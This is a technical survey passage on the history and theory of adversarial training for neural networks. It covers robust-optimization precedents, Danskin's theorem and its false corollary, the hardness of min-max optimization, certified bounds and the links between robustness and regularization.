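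Researchers soon noticed the connection. In 2015, Shaham and colleagues cited this method, alongside Mutapcic and Boyd's, as closely related to their own. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017) treated robust optimization and adversarial training as equivalent problems. Its 2021 revision put the methods of Mądry and colleagues and of Ben-Tal's group under one general scheme, in which one player generates bad data by online learning and the other minimizes the loss on that data. The scheme fits the objective of Mądry and colleagues better than their algorithm, since PGD usually starts afresh for each batch instead of learning from earlier rounds.

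Pokutta and Xu also found a flaw in the second algorithm by Ben-Tal and colleagues, which allows nonconvex uncertainty sets and chooses the data partly at random. In their counterexample, the decision $x$ must satisfy $u\cdot x\ge 1$ for every $u$ in a triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(2,1)$. No such $x$ exists, because the values of $u\cdot x$ at the first two corners always sum to zero. But the algorithm only picks corners, and for any single corner the solver can find an $x$ with $u\cdot x\ge 1$, so the algorithm reports success. The regret bound assumes that the opponent doesn't know the learner's latest random choice, but here the solver is given that choice before it responds. The gradient version makes no random choices, so the problem does not affect it.

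### Disturbances that leave the input alone

Worst-case analysis of neural network training is older still. It comes from $H^\infty$ control, a branch of engineering that designs systems to limit the effect of the worst disturbance of a given energy (the sum of its squares). In 1993, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath showed that backpropagation, the usual way to train a network by gradient steps, is locally optimal by this worst-case criterion.

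The linear case, which they treated in *H^∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm*, makes the meaning clearer. A model with unknown true weights $w$ receives inputs $h_i$ and targets $d_i = h_i\cdot w+v_i$, where $v_i$ is a disturbance. The least-mean-squares algorithm, or LMS, updates its estimate $\hat w$ by a gradient step after each example, with step size $\mu$. Among all such estimators, it minimizes the largest possible value of

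$$\frac{\sum_i \big(h_i\cdot w-h_i\cdot\hat w_{i-1}\big)^2}{\|w-\hat w_0\|_2^2/\mu+\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the energy of the prediction errors, and the denominator combines the error in the initial guess with the energy of the disturbances. For small enough steps, the ratio never exceeds 1. Suppose the true weight is 1, the initial guess is 0, the step size is 0.5, and the input is 1 twice. A disturbance changes the first target from 1 to 0. The algorithm's prediction matches this disturbed target, so its guess stays at 0, and both predictions are off by 1 from the undisturbed targets. The ratio is $2/(2+1)$, or about 0.67.

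The disturbance in this analysis changes the target but not the input. The training algorithm doesn't search for a worst case, because ordinary gradient steps already provide the guarantee. A network trained by backpropagation can therefore be robust in this sense and still classify a slightly altered image of a pig as an airliner. Hassibi and Kailath later derived training algorithms with a global guarantee in *H^∞ Optimal Training Algorithms and their Relation to Backpropagation*, but each update requires all earlier weight estimates. Backpropagation is a practical approximation to these algorithms.

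$H^\infty$ control can describe adversarial training if the disturbance is moved to the network's input. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, treat the layers of a network as successive moments in time and the input as the starting state. An attacker who alters the image disturbs the starting state, which is a special case of the $H^\infty$ problem. This interpretation came after adversarial training was developed, and leads to a different kind of training from the one Hassibi and colleagues analyzed.

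### Old steps in a new loop

The three optimization algorithms have the same two-part structure as adversarial training, but divide the work differently.

| | Adversarial training with PGD, 2017 | Scenario lists, 2009 | Bad neighbors, 2010 | Repeated play, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the worst case | Several projected gradient steps per image | Any exact or approximate search | Gradient ascent from several starts | One projected gradient step per constraint |
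| Response | One gradient step on the parameters | Full solution for all scenarios on the list | One step away from all bad neighbors | Full solution for the current data |
| Memory of earlier worst cases | Only through the parameters | The list | Mainly through the current design | Current data and the average of past decisions |
| Scope of the search | A new random batch each time | All constraints | The whole problem | All constraints |

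Nearly every element of the 2017 method therefore had a precedent. Teo and colleagues described the gradient step on a worst-case training example for support vector machines in 2007. Mutapcic and Boyd had the sign step and random restarts by 2009, and Bertsimas and colleagues had repeated gradient search on a nonconvex cost in 2010. Biggio and Roli are right that gradient search for worst cases was already known. The optimization literature is better evidence for this than the 2013 attack, because the search was already inside the optimization loop there.

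None of these works before 2013 combined neural network training with a new iterative search for damaging inputs as the parameters changed. Szegedy and colleagues did so in rough form at the end of 2013, and Mądry and colleagues made the combination work in 2017. The optimization papers gave no reason to expect this success, because their guarantees depended on exact worst cases or convexity, and their tests were small.

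This verdict would change if an earlier neural network turned out to have been trained on inputs from an iterated worst-case search. Control engineering would be a good place to look, because engineers there used both neural networks and worst-case design long before 2013. To count as a full precedent, the training would have to repeat the search against the updated network and change the inputs, not only the targets or the weights. A network trained on single sign steps before 2014 would matter less, because it would predate FGSM training but leave open who first made multi-step training work.

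## Whether the older theory justifies the newer method

The guarantees of the older algorithms do not extend to deep networks, but Mądry and colleagues used one theorem from optimization to justify the central step of their method, updating the parameters at the attacked inputs. The corollary they drew from the theorem is false, though the method still works.

### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

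Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one example after the change $\delta$, and let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ be its worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, describes how $\phi$ changes when the parameters start to move. It assumes that $S$ is compact, as every norm ball is, and that the loss is continuous and differentiable in $\theta$, with a gradient that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. It does not assume convexity. Under these conditions, $\phi$ has a rate of change in every direction $h$:

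$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every change that attains the worst case. If there is only one such change, $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that change. Training may then treat the attack as fixed, even though the worst change moves when the parameters do.

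Mądry and colleagues went further, claiming in a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximizer $\bar\delta$, unless it is zero, is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof sets $h=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximizers, $\phi'(\theta;h)\ge h\cdot h>0$, so the worst-case loss rises along $h$. They concluded that it falls along $-h$, which does not follow, because a function can rise in both directions, as $|t|$ does at zero. By the theorem, the slope along $-h$ is a new maximum over all the tied attacks, and an attack other than $\bar\delta$ may attain it.

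A model with two parameters might have the worst-case loss $\phi(t)=t_1+2|t_2|$. This is the maximum of two linear functions, $t_1+2t_2$ and $t_1-2t_2$, each of which is the loss under one of two attacks. (Adding a constant would make the losses positive without changing anything else.) At the origin the two losses are equal, and their gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$.

| Direction of the step | Rate of change under attack 1 | Rate of change under attack 2 | Rate of change of the worst case |
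|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| $(-1,-2)$ | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| $(-1,0)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A gradient step of size 0.1 against attack 1 moves the parameters to $(-0.1,-0.2)$ and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.3. A smaller step also raises it, but by less. A step of 0.1 along $(-1,0)$ lowers it to $-0.1$, so a descent direction exists, but neither attack's gradient gives it.

Six years after the corollary first appeared, Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) published a counterexample to it in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. They stressed that no choice of learning rate removes the problem.

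### Descending from several attacks at once

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It finds several high-loss changes to the same training example, computes the gradient at each, and looks for a direction that lowers the loss under all of them. It does this by finding the shortest weighted average of the gradients and stepping in the opposite direction. In the example with gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, the weighted averages fill the segment between them. The shortest vector on that segment is $(1,0)$, so the step is along $(-1,0)$. Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo had used the same geometry in 2010 to move a design away from all nearby designs that performed badly.

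On CIFAR-10, DDi training was more stable than PGD training and made networks robust faster in the early stages when the networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, which rescales values using the average and spread of the current batch. PGD training still did better with the usual rectified linear units and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory cannot explain why. DDi therefore helps most in the setting that the theorem covers, which is not the one most people use.

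*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later reported less favorable results for classifiers of film reviews. Under an attack that replaces words, a DDi-trained classifier seemed to keep an accuracy of 56.5%, but its extreme overconfidence had disrupted the attack's search. When the attacker searched on a copy with rescaled scores and used the results against the original, accuracy fell to 18.4%, about the same as the 18.8% of a classifier trained without attacks. The accuracy of a PGD-trained classifier similarly fell from 58.0% to 17.7%.

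### Exact ties and near ties

One reply to the counterexample is that exact ties may be rare in practice. Mądry and colleagues made a similar argument about a different problem, the kinks in rectified linear units. They argued that the points where the gradient jumps have measure zero, so training should never land on one.

A similar argument shows that, at almost every $\theta$, any exact maximizer gives the true gradient, even if there are several. Under the theorem's conditions, $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz (its slope stays bounded near any point), so it is differentiable almost everywhere. Suppose $\phi$ has gradient $v$ at $\theta$, and let $w$ be the loss gradient at any maximizer. By Danskin's theorem, $h\cdot w\le h\cdot v$ for every $h$. Choosing $h=w-v$ gives $\|w-v\|_2^2\le 0$, so $w=v$.

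This makes the corollary hold for infinitely small steps, but real steps have a length. Suppose the example starts at $(0,0.05)$, where attack 1 is strictly worse and $\phi=0.1$. A step of size 0.1 against its gradient ends at $(-0.1,-0.15)$, where attack 2 is now worse and $\phi$ has risen to 0.2. Only a shorter step would have reduced $\phi$. Whether the corollary holds for real steps therefore depends on how often two quite different attacks come close to a tie.

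Clearly separate changes to an input probably often produce similar losses. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that searches from different starting points end at such changes, much as Mądry and colleagues had found when they restarted their searches. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the worst input moves smoothly with the parameters if it lies inside the perturbation set and the loss curves downward in every direction there. Where the worst input jumps, the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump too.

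Yet the next step can correct a bad one. After the step from the origin to $(-0.1,-0.2)$, attack 2 is the worst, and a step against its gradient leads to $(-0.2,0)$, where $\phi=-0.2$. The sideways movements cancel, so the two steps together go in the right direction. This is not guaranteed for a nonconvex loss, but it is a plausible reason why PGD training tolerates ties. In the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) calls the corollary "proven wrong" but adds that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

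### Attacks that miss the maximum

Ties matter less than the possibility that the search stops at a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledged that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but that training still seems to produce robust networks, at least against the kind of change they were trained on.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks in the network, and finds that this version still requires at least one true maximizer. Without one, the update can be useless. Suppose one attack causes a loss of 1 for every value of the parameter $\theta$, and another causes a loss of $1+\theta^2$. At $\theta=1$ the worst-case loss is 2. A search that stops at the first attack returns a gradient of zero, so training halts, although moving $\theta$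 to zero would halve the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues defended their use of local maxima by arguing that each one is the true maximum within some smaller region $S'$ of the perturbation set $S$, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to $S'$. If that maximum is unique, a small training step lowers the loss on the attack that PGD found. But the step may raise the loss elsewhere in $S$, and $S'$ changes from one step to the next, so progress against each attack does not guarantee robustness across all of $S$.

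### How hard min-max problems are

Even a correct descent direction would not show that training arrives anywhere. For a nonconvex loss, nobody expects an efficient method that always finds the best parameters, with or without an attacker. A more modest goal is an approximate stationary point, a pair $(\theta,\delta)$ from which neither player can improve by more than $\varepsilon$ to first order:

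$$\nabla_\theta f\cdot(\theta-\theta')\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_\delta f\cdot(\delta'-\delta)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all allowed }\theta',\delta'.$$

Ordinary minimization of a smooth function takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient computations to reach the corresponding goal, which is 10,000 times a constant when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Min-max problems that are nonconvex for one player but concave for the other are also manageable.

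In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that the general min-max problem is much harder, but only for problems where the players' choices constrain each other. Adversarial training has no such constraint, because the attacker may make the same changes whatever the parameters are. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues write in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) that the 2021 lower bound holds even when the loss is concave for the attacker, a case that is tractable when the constraints are independent. The joint constraints therefore caused at least part of the hardness.

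The question for independent constraints stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a huge set of points forms one-way paths, where each point has at most one way in and one way out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist, but following the path to it could take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is as hard as any problem in this class, and most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists for it.

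In earlier hardness proofs for games, one player copies the other, which requires the players to have separate objectives. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built a loss that encodes two hard problems. At any stationary point, either the players' variables encode a solution to the first problem, or some of them coincide, which gives a solution to the second.

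Their result also shows how min-max problems differ from minimization. Gradient descent with small enough steps lowers the loss each time, so the loss measures progress. When a second player raises the loss that the first has lowered, such a measure may not exist, and the players can cycle.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues removed the dependence on unproven assumptions about PPAD. They showed that any algorithm that can only query the loss for its value and gradient at chosen points may need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables. This holds even with unlimited computation between queries, and even if the required accuracy tightens only polynomially as variables are added. Since PGD training uses only such queries, no general convergence theorem can guarantee that it reaches a stationary point in a reasonable time.

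Work later in 2026 found that simpler problems are also hard. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves hardness for problems with only two variables, and reports that two other groups proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses with many variables. In two dimensions, searching a fine grid finds an approximate solution after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, so the two-variable result can only apply at very high accuracy, which neural network training does not need.

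### What the hardness results imply for networks

A lower bound of this kind means that every algorithm fails on some loss function in the class. The functions in the proofs encode logical circuits, and nobody has shown that the loss of an image classifier resembles them. One slide in Cevher's lecture is headed "Hardness results have never been a barrier for ML researchers". Ordinary network training supports the remark, since researchers train networks even though the problem is also intractable in the worst case.

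The results also concern a slightly different problem. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a small worst-case loss, and those parameters need not be part of a stationary point. Suppose the loss is $td+d^2$, where $t$ is the model's parameter and $d$ is the attack, both between $-1$ and 1. For any $t$, the loss is highest at $d=1$ or $d=-1$, so the worst-case loss is $1+|t|$, which is smallest at $t=0$. Yet neither $(0,1)$ nor $(0,-1)$ is stationary, because changing $t$ would lower the loss if the attack stayed fixed. The pair $(1,-1)$ is stationary, since no small change in $t$ lowers the loss and no small change in $d$ raises it. But at $t=1$ the attacker could switch to $d=1$ and cause a loss of 2, twice the optimal worst-case loss.

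Adversarial training can therefore succeed even if stationary points are hard to find, and finding one would not prove that a network is robust. But the hardness results rule out a proof of convergence that uses only the smoothness of the loss, so a proof would have to use some specific property of neural networks or their data.

### Convergence for very wide networks

One such property is extreme width. When the layers of a network are wide enough, training can fit the data while moving each parameter very little from its random starting value $\theta_0$. The network's output then stays close to a linear function of the parameters,

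$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

although it is still nonlinear in the input. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss under any fixed attack is then nearly convex in the parameters. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the outer problem becomes tractable, as it was for the support vector machines of Teo and colleagues in 2007.

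Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used this approximation together with a regret argument from online learning. In simplified form, let $\delta_t$ be the attack at step $t$ and $r_T$ the average regret after $T$ steps, which shrinks towards zero. Then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g(\theta_t,\delta_t)\;\le\;\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g(\theta,\delta_t)+r_T\;\le\;\min_\theta\,\phi(\theta)+r_T.$$

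The first inequality is the regret bound, which relies on convexity in the parameters. The second holds because no attack causes more than the worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network can bring the smallest worst-case loss on the training data close to zero, so the loss under attack approaches zero too.

This argument works even if the attack is weak. The inequalities hold even for an attacker who never changes the input, in which case they describe ordinary training. The theorem therefore explains why Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss on attacked images fall, but the true worst-case loss could still be high. The theorem also does not show how the network performs on new images.

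Gao and colleagues' proof requires a width that grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, and it assumes an activation function that nobody uses in practice. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020), Zhang and colleagues reduced both the required width and the running time to polynomial and used rectified linear units, under an assumption about how well separated the training examples are. Practical networks are far narrower than such proofs require, and their parameters move far enough for the linear approximation to fail. These theorems come closest to justifying the training loop for deep networks, but they rely on the network behaving like the older convex models.

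### Bounding the worst case from above

The safe approximations of robust optimization provide an upper bound $U(\theta)$ on the worst case, whereas an attack provides a lower bound:

$$g(\theta,\delta_{\text{PGD}})\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)\;\le\;U(\theta).$$

Training a network to minimize a lower bound on its worst-case loss can leave the worst-case loss itself high, as happened with the FGSM-trained networks that had no accuracy under PGD. Minimizing an upper bound avoids this problem because the worst-case loss cannot exceed the bound.

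Two groups brought this practice to neural networks within months of the 2017 paper. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose variable is a matrix, to bound the worst case for a network with one hidden layer. They trained the network and the bound together, and proved that no attack changing each MNIST pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%.

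Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handled deeper networks and brought the provable error down to 5.8% under the same limit. They first work out a range $[l,u]$ for the input $z$ of each rectified linear unit. If $l<0<u$, the output may be any value that is at least 0, at least $z$, and at most

$$\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

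These limits form a triangle around the unit's true graph. Relaxing every unit in this way turns the search for the worst case into a linear program. Any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid upper bound, so training can use a quick approximate solution without losing the guarantee. Globerson and Roweis had used linear programming duality for the same purpose in 2006, but their bound was exact.

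The network $f(x)=|2x_1-x_2|+|2x_2-x_1|+|x_1+x_2|$ from the discussion of robust optimization shows how loose the bounds can be. Its true maximum over the square is 6.

| Method | Value for the maximum of $f$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient search from $(0.1,0.1)$ | 4 |
| True maximum | 6 |
| Triangles around the six units | 8 |
| Separate intervals for the six units | 16 |

The simplest bound, interval propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. It allows $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$ to be large at the same time, which is impossible, so its bound is twice the triangle bound. Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. Dividing the square into quadrants lowers the triangle bound to 7, and a further split by the sign of $x_1+x_2$ gives exactly 6. Programs that verify trained networks split cases this way, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number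 of units.

Loose interval bounds often train better networks than tighter bounds do, contrary to what one would expect. Jovanović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter bounds are harder to minimize because they change more abruptly with the parameters or depend on them in a more complicated way. A tighter bound can only help in robust optimization, which usually solves the approximate problem to optimality, but training a network by gradient steps also requires a bound that is easy to minimize that way.

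*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) explicitly returned to the older practice. Bertsimas had worked on robust optimization for nearly two decades by then, and the team used that field's tools to derive its bounds. They expanded the whole network at once instead of bounding each layer in turn. One of their two methods treats the network as linear around each input and applies the dual-norm formula. It is fast but gives no provable bound, and it matched the leading methods for small perturbations. The other method does give a provable bound, and networks trained with it were considerably more robust to large perturbations than those trained with the leading methods.

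Guarantees reduce accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, the certified network of Wong and Kolter misclassified 1.8% of clean images, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-10. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) reports a provable accuracy of about 63% and a clean accuracy of about 80% when each pixel can change by up to 2/255, and about 35% and 53% at the usual limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored far higher than these last two figures, under AutoAttack and on clean images respectively, partly because it was much larger and had far more training data.

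De Palma and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval bound. This average is not an upper bound, so a verifier has to check the trained network to provide the proof. Certified training has thus moved partly back towards adversarial training. Progress has also been slower than published comparisons suggested. In *CTBench*, Mao and colleagues (2025) retrained the main methods under equal conditions with careful tuning. Nearly all improved on their published results, and the recent methods lost much of their advantage over the older ones.

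### Whether the attacker should maximize the loss

Both kinds of bound apply to the training loss, but an attacker wants the model to give a wrong label. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that the min-max formula gives the attacker the wrong objective. Training minimizes cross-entropy because the error count is flat almost everywhere, which makes it useless for gradient methods. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so making it small also makes errors rare. But an attacker can make an upper bound on the error large without causing an error.

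In an example from Cevher's lecture, a network chooses among four labels, and the correct one is "dog". One change to the input results in a probability of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat". Another results in 0.26 for "dog" and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other labels. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.49\approx 0.71$ in the first case and $-\ln 0.26\approx 1.35$ in the second. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the second change, although only the first causes the network to misclassify the input.

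Robey and colleagues instead let the attacker maximize the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means an error. In the example, the largest margin is about 0.04 after the first change and $-0.04$ after the second, so this attacker picks the first. Their method searches for the change that maximizes the margin for each wrong label, keeps the one with the largest margin overall, and updates the model on the cross-entropy at the changed input. On CIFAR-10, this means nine searches per image, one for each wrong label. The attacker and the model now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

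The lecture compares this method, called BETA, with PGD training on CIFAR-10. The number after each name in the table is the number of attack steps used in training. "Best" is the most robust network saved during training, and "last" is the final one. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
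|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA's clearest benefit is that it nearly eliminates robust overfitting. Under 40-step PGD, the PGD-trained network lost more than six percentage points of accuracy between its best and last versions, while the BETA network trained with the same number of steps lost 0.2. But the best versions of the two networks are almost equally robust, and using 20 steps in BETA gains less than a point under APGD. Overfitting also looks milder under APGD, where the PGD-trained network lost less than two points.

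The objection is right in principle, but cross-entropy was a good enough substitute for the attacker's real aim in these experiments. Mądry and colleagues found much the same in 2017, when an attack that maximized the margin fooled their CIFAR-10 network no more often than PGD did.

Correcting the objective also takes the method further from the older theory. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the attack fixed when computing the gradient for the model's parameters, because the attacker maximizes the same loss that the model minimizes. If the attacker maximizes the margin while the model minimizes cross-entropy, a small shift in the attack can change the cross-entropy to first order. The theorem then no longer justifies the update, even if the attack is exact and unique.

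## Which older results had to be found again

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ for logistic regression. It closely resembles a regularization penalty, which is added to the training loss to help a model generalize. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had already proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) that a standard penalty on the weights exactly equals the damage a certain kind of attacker can do.

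### One budget for the whole training set

Their attacker has a single budget $c$ and may divide it among all $m$ training examples. Suppose no linear classifier gets every training example right. Then for any weights $w$ and offset $b$,

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big]_+ \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+ \;+\; c\,\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The proof has two steps.

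1. A change $\delta_i$ worsens the score of its example by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss rises by no more than that. The total damage is therefore at most $c\,\|w\|_*$.
2. Every classifier gets at least one example wrong. The hinge loss of that example is already positive, so it rises by the full amount when the score worsens. An attacker who spends the whole budget there reaches the limit.

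The running example has weights $(2,-1)$. Of two inputs with label $+1$, $(1, 0.5)$ has a score of 1.5 and no hinge loss, and $(0.5, 2)$ has a score of $-1$ and a hinge loss of 2. An attacker with a total budget of 0.2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm raises the loss most by using it all on the second input. The loss then rises by $0.2\times\|w\|_1 = 0.6$, to 2.6. Using the whole budget on the first input would add only 0.1.

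Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, so both inputs would move and the loss would be 2.7. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of uncertainty set, which they considered too conservative because the total disturbance can be as large as $mc$. They cited earlier work in which ordinary penalized classifiers often did better under neutral noise. Separate budgets make more sense against an attacker, since a spammer can disguise every email.

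The 2008 theorem had a precedent in 1997, when El Ghaoui and Lebret connected robustness with regularization for least squares. According to *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), the theorem was new because it derived a classifier's penalty from robustness. Most earlier robust classifiers started from a support vector machine that already had a penalty. Xu and colleagues credit Bertsimas and Fertis with finding the linear case independently in 2008, so optimization researchers duplicated each other's work too.

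Xu and colleagues used the theorem to explain why support vector machines generalize, by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, nearly every test example can be matched with a different training example that has the same label and lies within a distance $c$. The penalty then bounds the difference in loss. But their proof divides the input space into cells of side $c/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. For 784-pixel images and $c=1$ there are about $10^{1135}$ cells, so the result holds only in a limit that no real training set approaches.

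Shaham and colleagues, who cited the theorem in 2015, reasoned similarly that many test points lie close to training points of the same class. The exact equality does not hold for deep networks, because they have no fixed weight vector $w$ and they often classify every training image correctly, which breaks the condition in the second step. For support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which also separate any training set, Xu and colleagues could show only that the penalized loss is an upper bound.

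### Penalizing the input gradient

For a network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can take the place of the weights. If the loss is nearly linear around $x$, the same dual-norm argument gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_*.$$

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, started from the min-max problem and derived this penalty for every $\ell_p$ norm. When the $\ell_\infty$ norm bounds the perturbation, the worst perturbation is the FGSM step and the penalty is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. They preferred the $\ell_2$ version, which treats all directions alike. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first general method to penalize the input gradient of the loss in complex models.

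In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) trained neural networks so that small changes in the input would change the output as little as possible. Their algorithm, double backpropagation, adds to the ordinary loss a term that depends on the network's derivatives with respect to its input. A journal version followed in 1992.

Training on such a penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which caused trouble again two decades later. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), two groups suggested gradient penalties in 2014 but had difficulty computing that derivative and used approximations instead. The 2016 paper presented an efficient backpropagation-style algorithm for it. Ross and Doshi-Velez later used double backpropagation, under its original name, as a defense against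 adversarial examples.

Lyu and colleagues trained on inputs moved by one gradient step, which approximates the penalty without differentiating a gradient. On MNIST, the $\ell_2$ version lowered a network's test error from 0.94% to 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for FGSM training. They tested robustness only with random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the error fell from 2.42% to 1.29% on MNIST but only from 16.88% to 16.80% on CIFAR-10. These results suggest that the penalty helps generalization, which was also its purpose in 1991, but do not show whether it stops an attacker.

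The approximation fails when the loss function is curved within the perturbation set. Suppose a linear model with weights $(2,-1)$ predicts a number instead of a label. Its prediction for $(1, 0.5)$ is 1.5. The loss is the squared error, and changing each coordinate by up to 0.2 can move the prediction by up to 0.6.

| Target | Loss without attack | First-order estimate of the worst case | True worst case |
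|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the prediction is perfect and the gradient is zero, so the estimate misses the attack entirely. The missing amount, 0.36, grows with the square of $\varepsilon$. Minimizing the penalty can worsen this problem because it favors networks with small gradients at the training images, regardless of their loss further away. The FGSM-trained networks of 2017 failed in a similar way.

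### Linear regression, solved exactly

Lyu and colleagues thought that an exact solution would be hard to obtain even for linear regression. With a single output it takes one line. The worst change pushes the prediction away from the target by $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, where $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients, so the training problem is

$$\min_\beta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-x_i\cdot\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

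which is convex. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, built a detailed theory on this formula, and they did cite the older work. They describe their version for classifiers as a generalization of the 2008 theorem. They also use a result from Xu's group on regression to place two methods in one framework. Limiting the change to each example gives adversarial training. Limiting the change to each feature, summed in squares over all examples, gives the square-root Lasso, a regression method that penalizes the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients.

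On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, adversarial training with perturbations limited in $\ell_\infty$ norm gave almost the same coefficients as the Lasso, the best-known method with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The methods differ more when there are more coefficients than examples. The Lasso and ridge regression, which penalizes the squared $\ell_2$ norm, approach the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly only as the penalty shrinks to zero. Adversarial training gives such coefficients for every perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ up to a threshold.

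A linear model can go through adversarial training and still fit noise in its training data perfectly. Suppose the only training input $x$ has length 1 and target 1, and the model's coefficients are $\alpha x$. The worst absolute error under an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ is $|1-\alpha|+\varepsilon|\alpha|$. Between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, this error changes at the constant rate $\varepsilon-1$. The best choice is therefore $\alpha=1$, an exact fit, if $\varepsilon<1$, and $\alpha=0$ if $\varepsilon>1$. Ridge regression instead gives $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks gradually as the penalty $\lambda$ grows.

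*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) noted that the available solvers were quite inefficient even though the problem is convex. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues published faster algorithms in 2025 to address this.

### Paying for protection

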